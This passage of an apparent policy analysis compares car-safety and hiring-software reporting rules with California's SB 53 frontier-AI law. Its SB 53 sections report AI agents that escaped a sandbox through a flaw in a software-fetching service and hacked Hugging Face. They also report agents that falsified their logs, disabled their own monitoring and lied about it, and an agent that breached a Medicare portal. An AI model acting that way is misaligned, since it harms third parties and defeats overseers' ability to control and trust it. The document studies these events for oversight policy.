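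The published reports don't show whether any company chose its roads for this reason. Companies did object to the ranking. In 2020, Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the last full year of figures, the California DMV now says the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

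The reports also left out the cars that mattered most to the public. Companies had to report disengagements only during testing, so a robotaxi service no longer appeared in the data once it had a permit for full commercial deployment. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements in simulations or in tests in other states.

Researchers learned more from the details in the reports than from the ranking of companies. In 2016 Vinayak Dixit and co-authors used the reports to show that test drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average. Drivers reacted more slowly as they covered more miles, perhaps because they had come to trust the car. In 2018 Subho Banerjee and co-authors analysed 5,328 disengagements and traced 64 percent of them to the machine-learning system. Both findings could help a company train its drivers or decide what to fix, and neither depends on comparing companies that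 count disengagements differently.

### California's new rules

On 28 April 2026 California approved new regulations that end the disengagement reports. The DMV justified the change by saying the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights". It also acknowledged that stakeholders had asked for a narrower measure to avoid reporting routine events.

Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies must now report every time a test driver takes over because of a "system failure", a malfunction that stops the car from driving itself reliably. They must do so "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't use a simulator to argue that a takeover was unnecessary. But companies still decide what counts as a malfunction. If a car misjudges a gap in traffic while its equipment is working normally, a company might not count that as one.

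The new measures of events are more precise:

- **Hard braking.** A company must report when a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. It must also say what the car thought it was braking for, including "no recognized object".
- **Stranded cars.** If a driverless test car gets stuck, the company must report how long it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.
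- **Traffic violations.** The police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

A car's sensors can record hard braking without anyone judging whether it was justified. A company could still tune its cars to brake just below the threshold for hard braking, which would be dangerous if a child ran into the road. The police notices are harder to manipulate because they come from outside the company.

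Companies testing driverless cars must now report system failures, stranded cars, braking and mileage every month in a standard electronic format, and must say so if they have nothing to report. Commercial services must now report some data too. A December 2025 draft had them reporting system failures every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The California DMV can also ask for sensor data and video from around the time of a failure. If it sees a danger, it can now limit how many cars a company runs, or where and when they drive, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Previously it relied mainly on suspending or revoking permits, which is a drastic response to a small problem.

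### Federal crash reports

NHTSA, the car-safety regulator that made poor use of carmakers' early-warning reports, took a different approach to automated driving in 2021. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars or "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake but need a human to supervise them. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the result was serious, such as a death or someone going to hospital. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched itself off just before impact.

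NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, up from one (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage are now exempt (Automotive Service Association, *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). A company also no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

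The longer deadline probably does little harm, but the other changes affect the data. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could be due to the $1,000 threshold alone. Duplicate reports had inflated some totals, but they also gave the regulator a second account of the same crash. NHTSA notes that companies reporting the same crash sometimes gave different values, which suggests at least one was wrong.

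NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system in October 2024 after finding four reports of crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. The crash-reporting order therefore led the regulator to act, which the disengagement reports usually did not.

Waymo has used its crash reports to argue that its cars are safer than human drivers. In a 2024 study, Kristofer Kusano and co-authors, most of them at Waymo, found that Waymo's driverless cars had police-reported crashes less than half as often as humans over 7.1 million miles. They could calculate a rate because Waymo knew its mileage. The federal order doesn't require companies to report miles, so outsiders can't calculate a rate for a company that keeps its mileage secret. A company whose cars automatically send back crash data may also report more crashes than a rival that must wait for customers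 to complain.

In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging. Within weeks of the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the DMV said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. The fines were small for a company owned by General Motors, but the suspension stopped its driverless service in the state.

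The omission came to light because there was a victim, video and emergency workers who had been at the scene. A false report about a near miss would have been much easier to hide.

It's hard to tell whether either set of reports made the cars safer. Every company testing on California's roads had to file them, so there is no comparison group, and the technology was improving quickly anyway.

### Hiring software in New York

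New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer that uses it must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for racial and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the software. The main figure in the audit is the "impact ratio", a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

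The law doesn't require any particular ratio. But a ratio below 0.8 falls short of the 80 percent guideline on hiring, so publishing one could lead to a lawsuit.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked whether employers were complying with the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. The searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

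The rest may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

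Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, so the published audits may make the software look fairer than it was. Some of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination case could cost far more, so an employer with a bad result might prefer to risk the fine.

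### The second year of audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 44 reports containing 116 audits. The law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the software, but for the 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 successors from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the software. Others replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so applicants could no longer compare the two.

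The later study's results looked worse than the earlier study's, with about 53 percent of audits having at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low, and because the later study covered more audits.

Some of the figures meant very little. A few auditors tested the software on invented data, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores usually look fair, however biased the real software is. More than half the audits also contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's formula.

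Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Take the example of 100 men and 100 women, and add 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be

40 / (100 + 50) ≈ 27 percent,

and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the software selected all 50, women would become the most-selected group, with a rate of 60 percent and a ratio of 1, and the ratio for men would be 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix as the others, the share fell to 28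 percent.

### Enforcement and its absence

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. But applicants rarely know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors made test complaint calls, 75 percent went to the wrong place.

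The comptroller reported, in a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

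The law did change some employers' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding the software even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law doesn't require an audit of the human recruiters who replaced the software, and they may be biased too.

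### Why crash reports worked best

| | California's disengagement reports | Federal crash order | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | System failures and takeovers needed for safety | Crashes | Selection rates by race and sex |
| What determines whether a report is due | The company's view of whether safety required a takeover | Mostly facts, such as an injury | The employer's view of how much the software influences decisions |
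| Who can check it | Mainly the company's own staff | Police, hospitals, victims and witnesses | Only someone with the employer's hiring records |
| Cost of not reporting | Possible loss of a permit | Fines of more than $20,000 a day | Fines of up to $1,500 a day, with no known enforcement by mid-2025 |

Crash reports were the most useful because companies had less say over what counted as a crash and other people could contradict their accounts. But someone may have to get hurt before there is anything to report. Disengagement reports were meant to give an earlier warning, but the company usually had the only record of what happened. California's new rules are meant to combine the strengths of both by requiring reports of hard braking and stranded cars, which happen more often than serious crashes and are easier to define than a necessary takeover.

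SB 53 avoids one weakness of the hiring law. Coverage depends on computing power and revenue, so a developer can't easily deny that it is covered. But the law's internal-use risk summaries are more like disengagement reports than crash reports, because they describe events that usually only the company has seen. California also has less power over an AI developer that misreports than over a driverless car company. It can seek a fine, but SB 53 doesn't create a permit that the state could suspend, as it suspended Cruise's.

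## Has the first year of frontier AI reporting changed what the companies do?

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. Leading AI developers had written new safety documents to comply with it, and outsiders had begun checking whether the companies kept the promises in them. There is much less evidence that the law made anyone run their models more safely. OpenAI did change how it worked in 2026, but mostly after its models attacked another company in July.

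### New documents for an old practice

Most of what SB 53 requires was already familiar to the largest developers, so they could meet much of it without changing what they did. In May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that included publishing a safety framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compared that pledge with six state bills, the European code and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine shared four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The paper concluded that the modest bills that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the strictest had failed.

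The law made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, and at least two companies now keep a separate document for regulators. OpenAI has had a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, since 2023. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also promised to apply specific safeguards at each tier.

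The European code lists the same four dangers, whereas SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation. OpenAI therefore seems to have written the document at least partly for EU regulators, and not only because of California's law.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Keeping two documents lets a company try ideas in its own policy without making each one a legal duty. But readers have to work out which promises are binding, and the company may follow one document and neglect the other.

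Redactions make the frameworks harder to judge, but a developer must at least describe its redactions. If its lawyers advise against making a promise, the developer can leave it out without explanation.

### A transparency score from before the law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

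These averages aren't strictly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit information, which raised scores partly because companies revealed things they hadn't published before. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The 2025 edition came out in December, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline. Even a later edition would be a rough test of the law, because the index gives a lot of weight to training data, computing power and how people use a model. SB 53 requires little or nothing about any of these, so a developer could comply perfectly and still get a poor score.

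### Alleged breaches

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have applied them.

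OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

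A framework doesn't restrain a company much if the company can decide what the framework means on the day it releases a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The second accusation came in September, when the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since May without publishing a risk tier for any of them. Forlini reported that the documents released with the models had no section on any of the four dangers in the new framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

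OpenAI did disclose some unfavorable information. It gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating under the older framework, "critical". But that framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test two months earlier. Without a tier, outsiders also couldn't tell which safeguards OpenAI had to apply.

The Midas Project could make this accusation because the promise and the later reports were both public. Comparing them required no leaked documents or technical skill. Nobody outside the state and the company can check the quarterly internal-use risk summaries this way.

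Neither accusation appears to have led to a public SB 53 case. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would pay $3 million.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them as agents, which work through a task with little human direction. The agents were supposed to stay in a "sandbox", an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

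The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an OES official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, so most of the law's definition did not apply. The remaining category covers deception of the developer, except in a test designed to provoke it. KQED interpreted the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

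That reading is open to question. OpenAI designed the test to make models hack, not deceive OpenAI, and METR, which investigated, found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The law also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could still have argued that it did not. A clearer definition might have led OpenAI to report the incident to the state, but only after the damage was done.

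The quarterly summaries didn't prevent the attack, though in principle they could have helped earlier. On the default schedule, OpenAI would have sent OES one by about the end of March and another by about the end of June. According to Mission Local, the company had detected irregular activity in May. But the summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have left this activity out if it had not formally assessed it.

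The public learned most of the details because OpenAI chose to let investigators in. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Their report explains the agents' actions far better than those of the managers, the people a reporting law is meant to influence.

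After the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also paused some internal work on Astra until its security controls were stronger. If OpenAI did what it described, these are real changes of the kind SB 53's supporters wanted. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to make them without any reporting duty, since its models had just done something that would probably be a crime if a person had done it.

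In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. This suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to look for the same problem or admit to it, even where the law doesn't require them to. OpenAI would benefit from a rule that made its rivals publish their failures too.

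### Three counts of the same problem

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A month later, California put the number of publicly disclosed incidents at 27, but OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 to the state's investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the 27 are among the incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators, the company had publicly disclosed at most a third of them.

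Some of the missing cases may have been trivial. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and does nothing there has in a sense escaped control, but few people would want the company to announce it. OpenAI might also have been withholding cases until it had fixed the flaws involved. Readers can't check either explanation from the totals.

It would be a mistake to treat the growing count as a measure of danger. The number of incidents a company publishes is

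*N* × *f* × *p*,

where *N* is the number that happen, *f* is the share the company finds, and *p* is the share of those that it publishes. Suppose a company has 20 incidents one year, finds half and publishes half of those, which makes 5. The next year it has 160, finds half and publishes a third of those, which makes about 27. Its models have become much more troublesome and the company has become less open. But it would publish roughly the same two totals if it had 160 incidents in both years and published a third of what it found, but went from finding 10 percent of them to finding 50 percent. In that case the only change is that it looked harder.

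Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have found them by searching its old logs afterwards, which would mean *f* had gone up. Or its new safeguards may have reduced the number of incidents after July. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve, so the count could rise even at a company that was managing its models better each year.

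SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

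California's law would have done little to help Australia even if OpenAI had fully complied with it. Without an injury or a qualifying deception, OpenAI did not have to file an incident report. A quarterly summary would have gone to OES, which has no clear authority to share it with a foreign government. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, and even a very candid report to the state doesn't give a company the prompt warning it needs to change its passwords and fix the vulnerability after an intrusion.

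In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents it was using internally had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were doing ordinary work, not taking a test, so these cases are closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack was. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported the cases to OES within 15 days or decided that they didn't increase the risk of a catastrophe enough to qualify.

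This makes it hard to judge whether companies obey even the clearest parts of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its title page: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances. Neither is specific to AI, and the title page doesn't mention SB 53.

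The state's choice to rely on older laws is understandable. SB 53 penalises missing reports, false statements and companies' breaches of their own frameworks, but it doesn't prohibit running a dangerous test badly. Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. The Unfair Competition Law's civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, although the total will depend on how many violations the court counts.

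OpenAI's public statements still matter to the case. The attorney general alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored signs that agents had escaped and did not follow its own internal policies. If the state wins on this point, developers will have a stronger reason to do what their safety documents describe or to promise less.

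The state seems to have learned more from investigating OpenAI than from its filings. The attorney general announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. OpenAI then acknowledged the 80 losses of control. Its quarterly summaries may have omitted that total, or OES may have had it but it had not reached the state's lawyers. In either case, the filings had failed to give the state a basic fact when it needed one. The only other possibility is that the lawyers already had the total and wanted an admission they could use in court.

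The state says even the subpoenas had limited success. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

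Fifteen states also jointly demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a similar complaint against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The nonprofits took these examples from newspaper and television reports because they can't see the filings at OES.

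### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the year's clearest case of safety tests changing what a developer did. The company had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Reuters relayed the news on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

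SB 53 may have contributed. To release the model, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and a bad result would have been awkward to explain. If its framework ruled out releasing such a model, doing so would have been illegal.

But OpenAI was already publishing test results with its models before the law existed, and it had reason to be especially cautious in September. The Midas Project had accused it of breaking SB 53, the attorney general had announced an investigation, and the Medicare breach had become international news. Customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI might well have made the same decision in a state with no AI law.

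OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not have to publish a transparency report on it. The model with the most worrying results was therefore exempt from the most detailed public disclosure. If OpenAI used the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risks of doing so, it should have included those results in a quarterly summary, and OES may know much more about the model than the public does. If anyone could confirm this, it would be one of the best arguments for the summaries.

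OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that its stricter requirements were slowing down releases.

### Anthropic's trade

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment, made in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training or deploying more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing risk reports, with some redactions, every three to six months. These reports must assess the dangers of its models and how well its safeguards work.

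Anthropic thus gave up a promise about conduct and added one about disclosure. As designed, its risk reports are better than anything SB 53 requires on a schedule. They are public, so researchers can criticise the reasoning, and they cover Anthropic's models as a group instead of one launch at a time. But Anthropic sets the rules for these reports and can change those rules, as it did with its promise to pause.

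SB 53 could have encouraged both the public risk reports and the removal of promises. A company that must prepare quarterly summaries for the state has already done some of the work for a public risk report. A company that faces penalties for breaking its framework also has a reason to remove the promises that are hardest to keep. The timing fits, since the new policy came less than two months after the law took effect.

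There are good reasons to doubt that the law was the main cause of the weaker promise. Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a separate document, so the penalty for breaking a framework did not clearly apply to its promise to pause. KQED cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Competition is a simpler explanation than the law, because a company that pauses alone loses customers and may not slow down anyone else.

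It is also unclear how much safety the old promise provided, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it with a valuable model waiting for release. Still, Anthropic gave itself more freedom to continue in February, and a reader who looked only at the volume of safety reporting would conclude that it had become more careful.

### Could the law have caused the changes?

SB 53 has no comparison group like those in the studies of mines and factories. It covers the leading American developers all at once, and the smaller developers that are exempt from most of its duties have different models, budgets and customers. The New York and Illinois laws won't provide a comparison group either, since they will apply to largely the same companies from January 2027.

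Comparing each company with its own past gives only weak evidence of whether reporting changed its behavior. OpenAI's models became far better at hacking between 2025 and 2026, so its safeguards would have had to change with or without a law. Newspapers, courts, customers and rival developers were also putting pressure on the company in the same months.

The order of events is more informative. OpenAI tightened its testing after Hugging Face caught its agents, and it began publishing many cases of misbehaviour after the attack had drawn wide attention to the problem. If the quarterly summaries had been a strong influence, we might expect OpenAI to have made some of these changes in the spring, when the first summaries were due. It may have taken other, unannounced precautions then, but they did not include a secure enough sandbox or monitoring that would catch hundreds of escaped agents.

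So far, no one has publicly linked a scheduled summary to a decision to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. This is weak evidence that the summaries don't work, because they are secret. An OES analyst could have asked a question in April that led a developer to close a dangerous loophole, and neither would have had to tell anyone. But the factories Tomar studied did not cut their emissions significantly while their reports were private, so there was little reason to expect private reports to have a large effect.

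The best evidence may come from California's lawsuit. If it goes ahead, the state can demand OpenAI's internal messages about its tests. Those messages could show whether managers worried about what they would have to tell OES, or whether the summaries came up at all.

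## What would make AI reports change conduct and not only documents?

Legislators can borrow from the older reporting programmes, but some of those programmes' results are a poor guide because AI developers differ from factories and mines.

Catastrophic risk has no common unit, whereas toxic releases can be measured in pounds. In the greenhouse-gas programme, facilities that had emitted more than their peers for the same output later made larger cuts. States could set numerical goals for refineries because the toxics inventory had already counted their releases. Both results depended on a common unit, so they are weak evidence about free-form AI reports. The misleading rankings of driverless cars are more relevant, because each company counted disengagements in its own way.

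There are also very few frontier developers, so the flood of reports from banks is a weak precedent. Forty summaries a year won't overwhelm OES. But researchers found errors in the toxics inventory by looking for odd patterns in thousands of figures, which they can't do with a few documents about different models. This strengthens the case for sending someone to inspect each company.

Several leading AI developers are not publicly traded. The mine-safety results are weaker evidence about them, because those results came from companies whose executives had to certify the figures and whose shareholders could sell their shares. The carbon results apply better to them, because managers seem to have cut emissions without much pressure from investors.

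Finally, the main scheduled AI reports are secret. The mine and British carbon rules made already public numbers more prominent, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of secret reports. Tomar's finding that private reporting did not significantly reduce emissions is more relevant.

### A unit for AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He also published OpenAI's own figures.

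A language model reads text in "tokens", which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Over a text of *N* tokens, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 50 percent, *L* is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. The proposed measure describes a model after "pretraining", when it has learned from a huge amount of text, but before "reinforcement learning", which rewards it for solving problems and behaving well.

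*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes a proposal under which developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. It quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

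Outsiders quickly found an acceleration in OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted them for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A single figure could not have shown this sevenfold change. The evidence is thin, covering only 13 models and a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the researcher Toby Ord worried the shape of the curve might be a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

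The disclosure also prompted a rival to publish, though no law required either company to do so. On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), "responding in kind".

But Kaplan opposed using loss alone as a limit. One objection is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

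| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If a rule restricted only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

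Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company's system splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range that worries Pachocki. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

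These objections are much stronger against a limit than against a reporting requirement. A developer has little reason to manipulate a figure that doesn't restrict it, although that would change once regulators attached consequences to the figure. Perplexity also measures ability, not safety. It is closer to the amount of a chemical that a plant handles than to the amount that escapes, so it could help a regulator decide which models to examine first.

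Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Testing whether a model can evade monitors comes closest to measuring danger directly. But the result depends on how hard the testers try to get the model to evade the monitors, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason not to try very hard.

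### Which models count?

Kaplan's article also showed a problem with the state laws. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in all three states. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded the threshold.

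If that guess is right, Anthropic still counts as a large frontier developer, because SB 53 requires only one model above the threshold. But most of the law's duties apply to "frontier models", and a model below the threshold isn't one, however capable it is.

| SB 53 duty | Does it apply to a large frontier developer's model below 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The company must have one, but it need not cover this model |
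| Transparency report at release | No |
| Quarterly internal-use risk summary | The company must summarise assessments of its larger models, but can leave this one out |
| Incident report | No |
| Ban on false statements | Yes for statements about following the framework, but probably not for statements about this model's risks |
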